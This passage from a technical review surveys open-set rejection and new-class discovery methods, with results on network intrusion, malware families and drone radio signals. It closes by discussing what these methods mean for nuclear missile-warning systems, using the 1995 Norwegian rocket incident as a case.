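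Like AutoNovel, the method assumes that everything in the collection belongs to a new class and that the number of new classes is known. Neither assumption holds for the sensor network's store, where 99.84% of the events belong to known classes. The third term would do harm there. If one group consisted of trucks on frozen ground, the term would push it away from the truck class, although the network should be learning to ignore the frost.

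### Choosing what the expert sees first

Active learning is the branch of machine learning that chooses which inputs a person should label. Most of it aims to improve accuracy on known classes, so it treats unknown inputs as a waste of the labeller's time. Lyu and Beksi (2026), in *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification*, train one network to give known inputs low energy and unknown inputs high energy, and discard everything above a threshold. A second network then ranks the remaining inputs by

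$$S(x) = U(x) + \beta\,E(x)$$

where $U$ is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, $E$ is the energy and $\beta$ is a weight. The expert receives the inputs with the highest scores, which tend to lie near the boundary between two known classes.

A system that must learn new threats needs the inputs that this method discards. Reversing the order wouldn't be enough, because the strangest recordings may come from broken sensors. Grouping helps because an expert can judge many events by checking a few. If clustering the store produces 20 groups and the expert checks ten random events from each, the work takes ten hours instead of the 751 needed for the whole store. This would miss drones that the clustering left ungrouped, so the expert should also check some of the highest-scoring single events. In the table above, the 615 events that pass the stricter threshold include 15 of the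 24 stored unknowns.

The level of detail in the labels also affects later discoveries. In *On-the-fly Category Discovery*, Du, Chang and colleagues trained the same method on bird photographs labelled by order, family or species. The method then split a test collection of 200 species into 81, 308 and 436 groups, respectively. Accuracy on new species was 9.4% with the coarsest labels and 22.9% with the finest. If the operators want to tell one type of drone from another, they shouldn't label all known vehicles "vehicle".

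### Errors that the loop carries forward

The six unknown events that the sensor network accepts as known never reach the store, and these are the drones that most resemble trucks or other known sources. The new drone class is therefore built from the 24 drones that were easiest to detect, and the next classifier will tend to miss the same kind of drone again. The problem is worse for a class whose events all resemble trucks. If such a class appeared once a day for a month and the network detected 10% of its events, only three would enter the store, and the other 27 would pass as ordinary traffic.

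Checking accepted events at random won't find these, because only about one in 47,500 is unknown. A better option is to keep a month of accepted events and run the updated classifier on them whenever the operators add a class. Once it has a drone class, the classifier may recognize some of the six missed drones. If the operators instead retrain the classifier on its own labels, the missed drones become examples of trucks, and the truck class expands to include them.

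Grouping errors can also cause labeling errors. Suppose a candidate class contains 24 drones and 12 trucks, and a hurried expert labels the whole group "drone". If the retrained classifier then misclassifies 1% of trucks as drones, and 3,000 trucks pass each day, it will report 30 false drones a day. These errors are harder to notice than false rejections because operators see a class name instead of "unknown".

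One safeguard is to compare the grouped inputs with the old classes as well as the new ones. *Continual Generalized Category Discovery* proposes VB-CGCD, which first clusters the unlabelled inputs and fits a bell-shaped distribution to each cluster. It then reassigns every input to the closest distribution, old or new, which often returns misplaced known inputs to their own class. The method separated new from known inputs with about 95% accuracy on datasets with plenty of images per class, but only about 65% on birds, with 30 images per species.

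The operators must also reset the rejection threshold after adding a class, because rejecting a drone is now an error. With 24 labelled drones, they might train on 12 and use the other 12 to measure how often the system rejects drones. Each test drone changes the measured rate by about eight percentage points, so the threshold for a new class will be a rough guess for months.

### Forgetting the old classes

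Learning new classes usually lowers accuracy on old ones. To measure this forgetting, *Continual Generalized Category Discovery* labels half the classes of a dataset and adds the other half, unlabelled, over five sessions. Each session also includes some data from earlier classes. Forgetting is the drop in accuracy on the originally labelled classes between the start and the end of the five sessions. The other columns give the average accuracy on new classes in the session where they first appear:

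| Method | Forgetting, CIFAR-100 | New classes, CIFAR-100 | Forgetting, birds | New classes, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptCCD | 21.7 points | 54.3% | 19.1 points | 47.2% |
| Happy | 12.1 points | 55.8% | 3.2 points | 35.3% |
| VB-CGCD | 6.9 points | 79.1% | 6.7 points | 56.5% |
| True labels, two stages | 5.1 points | 83.8% | 5.1 points | 79.7% |

Some loss remains even with correct labels for every class (last row), because more classes create more chances for confusion. Happy lost less than that on birds, but only because it learned so little about the new species.

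VB-CGCD leaves the embedding network unchanged after the first stage, so shifting embeddings can't reduce accuracy on old classes. Old classes can still lose inputs to a new class whose estimated spread is too wide. Suppose trucks have a mean of 5 and a spread of 1, and drones have a mean of 12. A truck at 8 is three spreads from the truck mean. If the drone class also has a spread of 1, the truck is four spreads from the drone mean and keeps its label. If the drone spread is estimated at 2 instead, the truck is only two spreads from the drone mean and is mislabeled as a drone.

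The spread of the new classes grows during training, so VB-CGCD stops training when that spread matches the average for the old classes. Removing this rule raised accuracy on new bird classes from 56.5% to 60.8%, but it also raised forgetting from 6.7 to 29.2 points. Operators who measured only accuracy on the new classes would think the longer training had worked better.

Forgetting is usually worse when the system starts with few labels and learns over more sessions. In a harder test, with a tenth of the classes labelled and nine later sessions, VB-CGCD lost 18.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 28.5 on birds. Happy lost 36.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 66.5 on TinyImageNet. A warning system that learned new classes every month would reach nine sessions within a year.

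More recent methods have reduced forgetting further. *GOAL* (2026) aligns classes to a fixed geometric structure and reports 16.1% less forgetting and 3.2% better discovery than earlier work, averaged over its datasets. Forgetting can also occur within a single round of grouping. *Solving the Catastrophic Forgetting Problem in Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) corrects this in SimGCD and reports improvements of 5.4% on birds and 5.1% on cars, mostly from better recognition of known classes.

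These benchmarks limit how much old data a method may keep. OpenGCD's fixed memory, for example, held 30 images of each bird species at the start but only 12 at the end. The sensor network has four known classes and gains only one or two a year, so its operators can keep every labelled event and retrain on all of them. That removes one cause of forgetting, although the classifier will still have to choose between old and new classes for events that resemble both.

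### Assigning each input as it arrives

On-the-fly discovery assigns each input a class as soon as it arrives. In the first method for doing this, Du and colleagues reduced each embedding to 12 numbers and kept only their signs, so if the numbers start with 0.3, −1.2 and 0.8, the code starts with 101. Each of the 4,096 possible codes counts as a separate class, so one changed sign is enough to create a new class. A simple version of the method produced about 1,500 codes for roughly 4,000 photographs of 200 bird species.

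The improved version, SMILE, reduced this to 436 codes by learning the signs of the numbers separately from their sizes, but it was still only 22.9% accurate on new birds and 16.3% on new cars. It also depended on the known classes being similar to the new ones. A network trained on birds was 7.7% accurate overall on cars, compared with 26.2% for one trained on cars.

Gu, Teng and He (2026), in *DP-BOA*, instead compare the evidence for a new class directly with the evidence for each existing one. For an embedding $z$, their method chooses the largest of

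$$n_k\,p(z \mid \text{class } k) \quad\text{for each existing class, and}\quad \alpha\,p(z \mid \text{new class})$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of inputs already in class $k$. The density $p(z \mid \text{class } k)$ measures how well $z$ fits the embeddings in that class, and the density for a new class comes from the typical shape and position of the labelled classes. The constant $\alpha$ is $10^{-9}$. Suppose 5,000 trucks have arrived, and an event has a density of $10^{-20}$ under the truck class and $10^{-6}$ under a new one. Multiplying the first density by $n_k$ gives $5\times10^{-17}$, and multiplying the second by $\alpha$ gives $10^{-15}$, which is larger, so the event starts a new class.

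After each decision, the method adds the input to the chosen class and updates that class's cloud. A class with one member has a wide cloud that narrows as more members arrive. Without these updates, accuracy on new birds fell from 51.6% to 27.0%. But updating also means an early mistake can affect later decisions, because a truck placed in the drone class changes what counts as a drone.

DP-BOA had the highest overall accuracy on eight of ten datasets, but its accuracy on new classes ranged from 12.7% on ImageNet-100 to 56.6% on photographs of pets. It created 177 groups for 196 car models, while a version of SMILE with longer codes created 896. But DP-BOA put only 19.7% of the new cars in the right group, so a realistic number of groups is weak evidence that their members belong together.

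Assigning each input to a class immediately lowers accuracy more on some datasets than on others. SimGCD, which trains on the whole unlabelled collection before assigning anything, beat DP-BOA, which assigns inputs immediately, by about six points on new bird classes and 25 on new car classes. Both used the same pretrained network, but the two tests differ in their details.

These methods are fast enough to handle inputs as they arrive. DP-BOA took at most 83 milliseconds per input, and the decision step of *PACO* (2026) mostly took less than one millisecond once the embedding was ready. The sensor network records an event only about every nine seconds. *TALON* (2026) also labels each input immediately, but it updates its network and stored classes only periodically to keep them stable.

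Rare events remain the main difficulty. If an on-the-fly method wrongly started a new class for one known event in 1,000, the sensor network would create ten false classes a day. The first drone would be one more class with a single member, which gives the operators no more information than a rejection until a second and third drone join it.

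## Results on cyberattacks, malware and military sensor data

Researchers have also tested rejection and discovery on network attacks, malicious software and radio signals from drones, where an unknown class may be a threat that someone has deliberately disguised. Results on photographs of birds and cars are weak evidence of how well a method handles such threats, because nothing in those photographs is disguised to avoid recognition.

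### Network intrusion

An intrusion detection system monitors computer network traffic for attacks. It usually works on flows, each summarising one exchange between two machines by features such as duration and the number of bytes sent. One way to catch new attacks is to train the system on normal traffic alone and flag anything that deviates from it.

In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* why so few of these anomaly detectors had reached operational use after years of research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding new ones. They also noted that errors can do serious harm, normal traffic is extremely varied, and realistic test data are scarce. The detectors report only that something is unusual, so an operator still has to work out whether it is an attack.

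Most of these complaints still apply. *IDSForge* (2026) describes detectors whose boundary around normal traffic is hard to interpret, goes out of date as traffic changes and shifts with small changes in the input, which leads to many false alarms. *Jev-IDS* (2026) shows that a detection rate can be misleading by itself. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, flagged every attack of the types missing from its labelled examples, but only 59.8% of its alarms were real attacks. The JEV detector flagged 62% of the new attacks without any labelled examples and 75% with the smallest labelled set tested. More examples lowered this slightly, to 72%.

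Those detectors separate attacks from normal traffic but don't identify whether an attack is of a new type. Open-set studies often address only the second task. In *MalRAG* (2025), a separate system first picks out suspicious flows, and the method then assigns each one to a known attack class or marks it as new. This task is easier because most normal traffic has already been removed, but the method never receives attacks that the first system misses.

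Lian and Guerra-Manzanares (2026), in *MI²DAS*, built the whole chain for industrial networks and tested it on the public dataset Edge-IIoTset. The first layer separates normal traffic from attacks. It caught essentially all attacks and was 95.3% accurate, so nearly all of its errors, about 4.7% of the test traffic, were normal flows wrongly flagged as attacks. The second layer separates known attacks from unknown ones. The best detector for unknown attacks rejected 88.2% of them. A different detector was best for known attacks and accepted 81.3% of them, so the two figures don't describe one system. This second detector wrongly rejected the other 18.7% of known attacks, almost four times the rate assumed for the sensor network.

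The third layer teaches the classifier new attack types from a few examples labeled by a person, rather than discovering them by clustering. The system then either labels similar flows automatically or has the person label those whose classification is least certain. After this step the classifier scored 90% on macro-F1, which combines precision and detection rate for each class and averages the results over the classes. This score is useful evidence of how well the classifier learns a new attack once someone has identified it, but it doesn't measure how well the system finds new attacks.

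Encryption hides the content of traffic but leaves some of its pattern visible. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) left Microsoft Teams, a video game and a game-streaming service out of the training data for a classifier of encrypted traffic. At a false rejection rate of 5%, a score based on the distance to the nearest class centre rejected 66% of the unknown flows, compared with 39% for the maximum softmax probability. All three were ordinary applications that were not designed to avoid detection.

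In the same experiments, the embedding that separated the known classes least was the best at rejecting unknown flows, and the one that separated them most was the worst. Spreading the known classes out covers more of the space, so an unknown flow is more likely to land near one of them. Jia and Chan's training loss for malware and digits is based on the opposite assumption, that pushing classes apart leaves empty space where unknown inputs will fall.

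### Old, simulated and mostly noisy attacks

Research on rejecting and then learning new attacks goes back at least to 2017, when Henrydoss and colleagues applied the Extreme Value Machine to intrusion data. This classifier models the outer edge of each class and can add new classes without being retrained from scratch. It performed about as well as an earlier open-set method that couldn't add classes this way. But the data came from the 1999 KDD Cup competition, which used traffic from a simulated US Air Force network, and both the attacks and the normal traffic were out of date long before 2017.

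Newer datasets have replaced it, but they share some of its weaknesses. Researchers generated the attacks in the widely used 2018 dataset with known tools. *FIRCE* (2026) reports that large stretches of this dataset and of UNSW-NB15, another popular one, contain no attack labels, so it had to keep a long history of traffic to have any attacks for retraining. Its tests mostly use denial-of-service attacks, which flood a machine with requests. It leaves detecting unseen attack families to future work.

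Floods are also a common choice for the hidden class. *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) hid all denial-of-service attacks from one dataset and only Slowloris, which ties up a web server with slow, unfinished requests, from another. The test sets contained equal numbers of known and unknown flows. A flood is one of the easiest new classes to notice and group because it produces thousands of similar flows in a short time. A careful intruder who logs in normally with a stolen password leaves far less evidence.

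Some of the most impressive figures don't measure the detection of unknown attacks. *Malware Clustering in the Wild*, a survey by Raguvir S, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a method that models traffic as a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions and sets aside flows that fit none of them. The classifier's detection rate for "unknown" attacks rose from 41.2% to 99.8% after people labelled these flows and the researchers retrained it, but by then the attacks were no longer unknown. On the first day, operators would see a rate closer to 41.2%.

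*LLM-based Continuous Intrusion Detection Framework for Next-Gen Networks* (2024) comes closer to discovering new classes. It presents unknown attacks in two batches, clusters each batch into candidate types and adds those types to the classifier. In the second batch, the best number of clusters was three. Retraining improved recognition of one kind of web flood, but precision became harder to maintain as new attacks arrived. *TAO-Net* (2025) uses a language model to name each unknown flow instead of clustering the flows or labelling them all "Other". This could save an analyst time if the application already has a name, but it seems less promising for an attack that nobody has described.

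### CADE: rejecting unseen malware families

Malware analysts sort malicious programs into families that share code and behaviour. In *CADE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) presented a system that rejects members of unseen families and explains each rejection. They tested it on malware and network attacks.

CADE first learns a compact embedding with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then tries to reconstruct it. The loss adds a second part that uses the family labels. If $d$ is the distance between the embeddings of two samples, and $y$ is 0 when they belong to the same family and 1 when they don't, the loss is

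$$L = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\left[(1-y)\,d^2 + y\,\max(0,\,m-d)^2\right]$$

averaged over the data. Here $\hat x$ is the reconstruction, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part, and $m$ is the distance beyond which two families count as far enough apart. With $m$ at 10, two samples of one family that lie 3 apart add 9 to the bracket. Two samples from different families at the same distance add 49, and at a distance of 12 they add nothing.

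The system then compares a new sample with each family. Let $d_i$ be its distance to the centre of family $i$, and let $\tilde d_i$ be the median distance of that family's own members. The score is

$$A = \min_i \frac{|d_i-\tilde d_i|}{\text{MAD}_i}$$

where $\text{MAD}_i$ measures how much the members' distances typically vary. CADE rejects the sample if $A$ exceeds 3.5. Suppose the members of a family usually lie 2 units from its centre, with a variation of 0.5. A sample 5 units away scores 6 for that family and looks foreign to it. Because of the absolute value, a sample exactly at the centre scores 4 and looks foreign too, which can hardly be intended, though it should be rare in practice.

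For Android malware, Yang and colleagues took 3,317 samples from eight families and hid each family in turn. For network traffic, they hid each of three attack types in turn. They compared CADE with Transcend, an earlier system based on p-values, and with an autoencoder trained without labels:

| Data | Method | Unknown samples detected | Rejections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware | CADE | 96% | 96% |
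| Android malware | Transcend | 90% | 76% |
| Android malware | Autoencoder without labels | 88% | 63% |
| Network attacks | CADE | 93% | 98% |
| Network attacks | Transcend | 67% | 64% |
| Network attacks | Autoencoder without labels | 99% | 61% |

Labels clearly helped here, even though separating the known classes hurt rejection in the encrypted-traffic experiments. One difference is that CADE stops pushing two families apart once the distance between them reaches $m$. Another is that the method compared with CADE in the last row of each group used no labels, whereas the encrypted-traffic study compared different ways of training.

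All of these figures somewhat overstate performance in practice. The evaluation ranks the samples by score and assumes that an analyst works down the list from the strangest. Yang and colleagues report results at the stopping point that gave the best balance of detection and precision, which they could find only because they knew the true families. Unknown samples were also plentiful, which raises precision. If a fifth of the samples are unknown, detecting 96% of them with 96% precision means wrongly rejecting 1% of the known samples. In the sensor network, the same rates would produce about 100 false rejections and one correct one a day.

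### A month of new malware at a security company

A security company, Blue Hexagon, gave Yang and colleagues a harder test. It supplied 20,613 malicious Windows programs from 395 families, collected between August 2019 and February 2020. They trained CADE on the largest families up to 10 January and tested it on the following month:

| Known families | Unseen families | Unseen families detected | Unknown samples detected | Rejections that were correct |
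|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 165 | 161 | 98% | 96% |
| 10 | 160 | 153 | 94% | 96% |
| 15 | 155 | 140 | 80% | 95% |

Detection fell as the number of known families grew. With more known families, the test included more new variants of those families, and some had drifted until they were further from the training data than the unseen families were. To keep its precision, the system had to stop earlier and miss more unknowns. Yang and colleagues say the unseen families had not necessarily become harder to separate. New variants of known families had caused a milder problem in the Android tests. With the FakeInstaller family hidden, precision fell to 82% at the point where the system had found every sample of it, partly because two known families had few early examples and their later versions looked new.

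Malware from a known family can look unfamiliar to a detector because programmers keep rewriting the code. An analyst might still want to see such a variant. When Yang and colleagues tested an ordinary malware detector on newer Android data, its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, had dropped from 0.99 to 0.70. Labelling 100 samples chosen by CADE and retraining the detector raised the score to 0.91, compared with 0.71 when Transcend chose the 100 samples.

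CADE's explanations address Sommer and Paxson's complaint that alarms give operators very little information. For a rejected sample, the system searches for a small set of features that separates it from the nearest known family. It replaces those features with the values of a typical family member and checks whether the sample's embedding moves towards the family's centre. One rejected program belonged to FakeDoc, a family that signs victims up for paid text-message services. Many of the features selected for it concerned permission to read and send text messages, which distinguishes FakeDoc from the nearest known family.

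The explanations worked better on malware than on network traffic. Replacing about 45 of 1,340 features brought 98% of the FakeDoc samples within the boundary of a known family. For a network attack called Infiltration, replacing features shortened the average distance by 80% but brought only 1.4% of the samples within the boundary. CADE leaves all rejected samples in one ranked list. Yang and colleagues suggest clustering them so an analyst can check a few from each group, but they did not test this.

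### Grouping new malware families

To find new malware families, researchers usually filter out known malware with a classifier and then cluster what remains (Mocko et al., 2025, *Clustering Malware at Scale*). *Online Clustering of Known and Emerging Malware Families* (2024) found that separating samples of known families from samples of new ones, and then clustering each set, gave purer clusters than clustering all the samples together.

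Purity is the share of samples that belong to the most common family in their group. If a group contains 40 samples of one family and 10 of another, it is 80% pure. Unlike clustering accuracy, purity tends to rise as samples are split into more groups, and a method that put every sample in its own group would score 100%.

*Classification and Online Clustering of Zero-Day Malware* (2023) applied the two steps to EMBER, a large public collection. The training data covered four families and ended in October 2018. The test stream came from November and December and included three more families: Emotet, Ursnif and Sivis. The system accepted a sample as known if its top probability reached 60%. Its balanced accuracy on the known families, which is the average of their individual detection rates, was 95.3%. It clustered the samples it didn't accept, with a purity of 47.6% for four clusters and 77.7%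 for ten.

These figures don't show that the system missed most of the new malware. The new families made up 13,440 of the 65,383 samples in the stream, or 21%, but the system set aside only 2.79% of the stream for clustering, about 1,800 samples. Even if all of these came from the new families, the system rejected at most 14% of the new samples and assigned at least 86% to known families. The 95.3% can therefore cover only the known families, and the purity applies to groups that left out most of the new malware.

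A much stricter threshold instead rejected too many known samples. It set aside 45% of the stream, more than twice the share of new families, so it must have rejected at least 30% of the known samples. The resulting groups were less pure at almost every number of clusters. In the sensor network, such a threshold would send about 3,000 ordinary events a day to the clustering step.

*Catch'em all* (2024) deliberately makes a similar compromise. Its method, MalwareDNA, handles both rare and new malware families by leaving more samples unclassified. This protects the accuracy of the labels it assigns but creates more work for whoever handles the remaining samples.

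*MDENet* (2023) found very few studies that both sorted malware into known families and rejected malware from new families. There is more work on clustering malware, but the survey *Malware Clustering in the Wild* notes that very little of it addresses changes over time or errors in the labels.

### Malware tests ordered in time

Malware samples carry a date, usually the day someone first submitted them to a scanning service. Researchers can therefore train on older samples and test on newer ones, as a real system must. On most benchmarks they instead split the samples at random, so the training data include samples from the same period as the test data, and often near-copies of the test samples.

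Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AndroTruth*, measured the difference. They collected 8,172 Android malware samples from 187 families and took every family name from a published expert report. With a random split, two existing classifiers, AndMFC and Meta-MAMC, named about 97% of samples correctly. Bai and colleagues then trained both on everything before a given year and tested them on later samples:

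| Training data before | Later samples, known families | AndMFC accuracy | Meta-MAMC accuracy | Later samples, new families | New families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 791 | 10.4% | 8.2% | 2,896 | 87 |
| 2021 | 2,163 | 16.2% | 11.3% | 885 | 58 |
| 2022 | 1,861 | 26.4% | 32.7% | 546 | 38 |

The accuracies cover only known families, so new classes did not cause the collapse. For AndMFC, the largest families probably account for many of the errors, because its average score per family was higher, between 26% and 35%. Samples from the same family also tended to stay together even when they were mislabeled. A rejection method added to such a classifier would have to distinguish new families from known ones that have changed too much for the classifier to recognize.

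Bai and colleagues also ran the two classifiers, AndMFC and Meta-MAMC, on the new families. Neither could reject a sample, so each new sample was assigned to a known family. When trained on data from before 2020, AndMFC assigned 41% of the new samples to the same known family. The assigned labels still partly matched the true grouping. Adjusted mutual information, which is near zero for random groups and 100% for a perfect match, was between 61% and 65% for AndMFC and between 52% and 56% for Meta-MAMC. The embedding or features behind such a classifier may therefore be a reasonable starting point for clustering new families, even though the family names it assigns are wrong.

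New malware makes up a far larger share of these tests than the sensor network's one event in 10,000. New families supplied 79% of the later samples in the first row of the table and 23% in the last. The way the collection grew explains part of this, since experts write reports about notable families and the largest family supplied 14% of all samples.

### Wrong names and late confirmation

Every result for a new malware family depends on correct labels. Most malware collections take their labels from antivirus products, which often disagree. Programs that reconcile these labels can agree on the wrong family. Two of them chose the same family name as each other, but a different one from experts, for 25% of the samples that both had labelled.

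Bai and colleagues found that training on reconciled labels lowered the classifiers' accuracy, measured against expert names, from 97% to about 60%. Grouping suffered less, with adjusted mutual information of 85% or more. Automatic labels may thus be good enough to check whether the samples in a candidate class belong together, but not to name the class. Some automatic labels can also be meaningless. Yang and colleagues found 8,417 samples in one version of EMBER assigned to a family called "high", a fragment of the phrase "Malicious (High Confidence)".

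Public expert reports covered 29% of the AndroTruth samples within 90 days of their first submission, but took more than a year to cover another 28%. An outside team might face similar delays in checking its own discoveries. These delays don't measure how long the malware went unnoticed, because security companies may have recognised some samples much earlier without publishing anything.

### Radio signals from drones

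A drone and its controller exchange radio signals whose pattern depends on the drone model. A receiver can record these signals at night and without a clear view of the drone, and it sends out nothing that would reveal its position. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an extension of OpenMax can reject unknown drone types.

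They cut each recording into slices of three milliseconds and turned every slice into an image of signal strength by time and frequency. The classifier had 20 known classes, one of which was background noise, and five hidden ones. Its training has four steps:

1. Train the network on the known classes.
2. Train a second network to generate artificial signals, and keep those that the classifier gets wrong.
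3. Freeze the layers that compute the embedding, and retrain only the last layer on the real and artificial signals together, with an extra "unknown" class.
4. Fit the Weibull distributions of OpenMax to the resulting logits.

The third step is the main change. An earlier method, G-OpenMax, retrained the whole network, which then learned to tell artificial signals from real ones. This left the artificial signals far from the real unknown signals, so they no longer helped to detect them. With the embedding frozen, the artificial and real unknown signals overlapped almost completely in a plot of the features.

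The gain over plain OpenMax was real but small. All three versions below used the same network design:

| Version | Known signals named correctly | Unknown signals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| G-OpenMax | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| Last layer retrained | 95.1% | 96.1% |

The rival method S3R rejected 99.2% of the unknown signals but correctly classified only 90.9% of the known ones. Gao and colleagues' proposed version had a false rejection rate of at most 4.9%, and 84% of its rejections were correct. At the same rates, about one rejection in 500 would be correct in the sensor network, where unknown events are much rarer. Processing took about 80 milliseconds per slice, which is fast enough for an immediate alarm.

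These results are good, but the conditions were easy. Researchers had recorded 15 of the drone types indoors, with each drone hovering five metres from the receiver. For the nine types recorded outdoors, Gao and colleagues used only the close-range recordings, because many signals from further away were too weak for training. They also removed stretches where the signal fell below a noise threshold. Without that cleaning, the proposed method rejected only 65% of unknown signals. They also assumed that only one transmitter was active at a time. Over a city or a battlefield, signals overlap, and the most important drone to identify may be the furthest away.

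Gao and colleagues only reject unknown inputs, whereas Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics*, also group the rejected signals and retrain their system. They use 18 known drone types and six hidden ones. The system computes a signal's Mahalanobis distance to each known class and rejects the signal if its distance to the nearest class is more than three standard deviations above the average for that class's members. New recordings of known drones may be rejected more often than the roughly one in 700 that a bell curve would predict, because these distances rarely follow a bell curve and the threshold comes from the training signals.

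The system clusters the rejected signals once it has enough of them. It tries several numbers of groups and scores each result with a weighted sum of four measures. Three of these, the silhouette score and the Calinski–Harabasz and Davies–Bouldin indices, measure how compact and separate the groups are. The fourth is the share of the variation that the groups explain, which has the smallest weight, 0.1. The silhouette score has the largest weight, 0.4, and can add at most that much to the total. The Calinski–Harabasz index, which the system divides by 1,000 and weights at 0.3, has no upper limit and tends to grow with the number of signals, so in a large collection it could decide the result alone.

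In a plot, the groups largely matched the six hidden types, but two types were each split between two groups. One of these types made up most of both its groups, apparently because a drone transmits differently when it hovers, records video or navigates. An operator could easily mistake these four groups for four new types of drone. The system then keeps only groups above a minimum purity. Measuring purity requires knowing the true types, so in the field a person would have to check the groups first.

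Liu and colleagues then retrain the classifier on up to 60 signals of each new type and at most ten stored signals of each old type. Accuracy on the old types stayed stable in their tests.

### Radar

Radar measures echoes, not transmissions, so it can also find a drone that sends no signals. Gao and colleagues mention a 2025 method by Tao and colleagues that combines a neural network with OpenMax to reject unknown drones by how their echoes vary with range. Gao and colleagues also note that radar has trouble with the fine detail that distinguishes types of drone, and with small, slow targets close to the ground.

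The standard public collection of radar images of military vehicles is MSTAR, which dates from the mid-1990s and usually has ten classes. If a tester hid three of them as unknowns, a method's average score would depend heavily on which three. Researchers have no comparable public record of how radar echoes from new equipment differ from those of old equipment over decades of service.

None of the network, malware or drone studies described here used recordings from a missile-warning system, so their detection rates can't be applied to one.

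### What makes discovery feasible

Discovering a new class takes many examples of it, but the number of samples can overstate their variety. CADE's network test included 11,732 flows from a password-guessing attack, even after Yang and colleagues had cut the dataset to a tenth of its size. One second of a drone's signal contains more than 300 three-millisecond slices. Any clustering method will find a group that large, but its samples may all come from one attacker on one afternoon or one drone in one room. The sensor network counts each passing drone once, so its 24 events a month are fewer but more varied.

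New malware families often have fewer samples than these figures suggest. Of the 187 families in AndroTruth, 91 have fewer than ten samples, while the ten largest account for over half the collection. A method that requires at least ten samples to form a group would miss almost half the families, even if it correctly rejected every unknown sample.

Malware labels are easier to confirm than labels for network traffic or drone signals, because an analyst can rerun a stored file, take it apart and correct its label years later. Network data are harder to revisit because some systems store only computed features and not the traffic itself, according to *MalRAG*. In the drone studies, researchers knew each device's type because they flew it or switched it on themselves. Someone who records an unknown drone over a real site has the signal, and perhaps a photograph, but may never learn its type.

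The fields differ most in whether their tests follow time order. CADE, the EMBER study and AndroTruth all trained on earlier malware samples and tested on later ones. The drone studies instead chose which types to leave out of training. Gao and colleagues left out the DJI Phantom 3, a model from 2015, and trained on newer ones such as the Mavic 3 from 2021. In real use, the Phantom 3 would have appeared first. Nobody knows whether following time order would have made the drone results worse, but on Android malware, switching from a random split to a chronological one cut accuracy on known families from 97% to between 8% and 33%.

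## Choosing for a warning system that must learn new threats

A missile-warning crew has only minutes to correct a wrong label, while a malware analyst can do so years later. RAND, a US research organisation, notes that the United States and Russia can each retaliate with hundreds of nuclear missiles within minutes of a perceived attack. If the incoming object is a new type, the crew's only example of it may be the one in flight.

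A missed attack and a false alarm can both be disastrous, though the harm from a false alarm depends on what it triggers. Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet procedure separated the alarm from the launch order. After an alarm, the leadership could issue a preliminary command, which only made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff then waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Under launch on warning, a country fires before the incoming missiles land, so a false alarm is far more dangerous. Russian doctrine has mentioned this option since 2020, although Podvig doubts that it is the preferred one. Gebara (2026) told a US House committee that China is shifting towards a similar policy.

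An opponent can also study the warning system and change how the opponent's missiles look to it. Nobody can measure what share of nuclear attacks a system would catch, because no warning system has ever faced one. Crews have to practise on simulated attacks, which can be mistaken for real ones. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site ran training data through the combat computer to show a visiting official how it worked, without telling his superiors. The data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the projected impact.

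### One unfamiliar rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and rose to about 1,500 km, which brought it into view of a Russian early-warning radar near Olenegorsk. Podvig writes that, by all indications, the warning system generated an alarm.

More than 600 rockets had flown from Andøya before, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005), but this one was much bigger than any of them. Its altitude and distance closely matched those of the Trident II, a US submarine-launched missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022).

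A closed-set classifier would have had to assign the rocket to one of its known classes. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) includes an account by former Russian diplomat Nikolai Sokov, who wrote that the computers classified the rocket as a combat missile. An open-set classifier would have done better only if it had scored the rocket as unfamiliar. That is doubtful because the rocket resembled the Trident, and rejection scores perform worst on unknown classes that closely resemble known ones.

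According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the radar operators reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination, the answer an open-set classifier would give. The general on duty decided to alert the highest levels, perhaps because he feared that even a lone missile could explode at high altitude and send out a pulse that disables electronics. The operators' answer was correct, but the general couldn't tell from it whether the missile was dangerous.

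Novel class discovery could not have helped that morning, because a single flight doesn't form a group. The trajectory showed whether the rocket was a threat. An officer at the warning station later told the newspaper *Izvestia* that it was heading for Spitsbergen, an Arctic island, and that nothing extraordinary was required. Radar supplies the series of positions and speeds needed to compute a trajectory, whether or not anyone recognises the object.

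People still disagree about how dangerous the incident was. A former CIA official called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". President Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the terminal that links the president to military leaders. Podvig thinks it unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and rates the danger at 3 out of 10, partly because the Russian system isn't designed to launch in response to a single missile. According to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, the Russian military insisted that its system had stopped the alarm at the right time, but officials never disclosed the details. Podvig's view is more convincing because it fits what he has documented about Soviet and Russian launch procedures.

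### Unfamiliar and dangerous are separate questions

How much a rejection reveals about an attack depends on how often attackers and peaceful launchers use unfamiliar objects:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid\text{unfamiliar})}{P(\text{no attack}\mid\text{unfamiliar})}=\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{no attack})}\times\frac{P(\text{unfamiliar}\mid\text{attack})}{P(\text{unfamiliar}\mid\text{no attack})}$$

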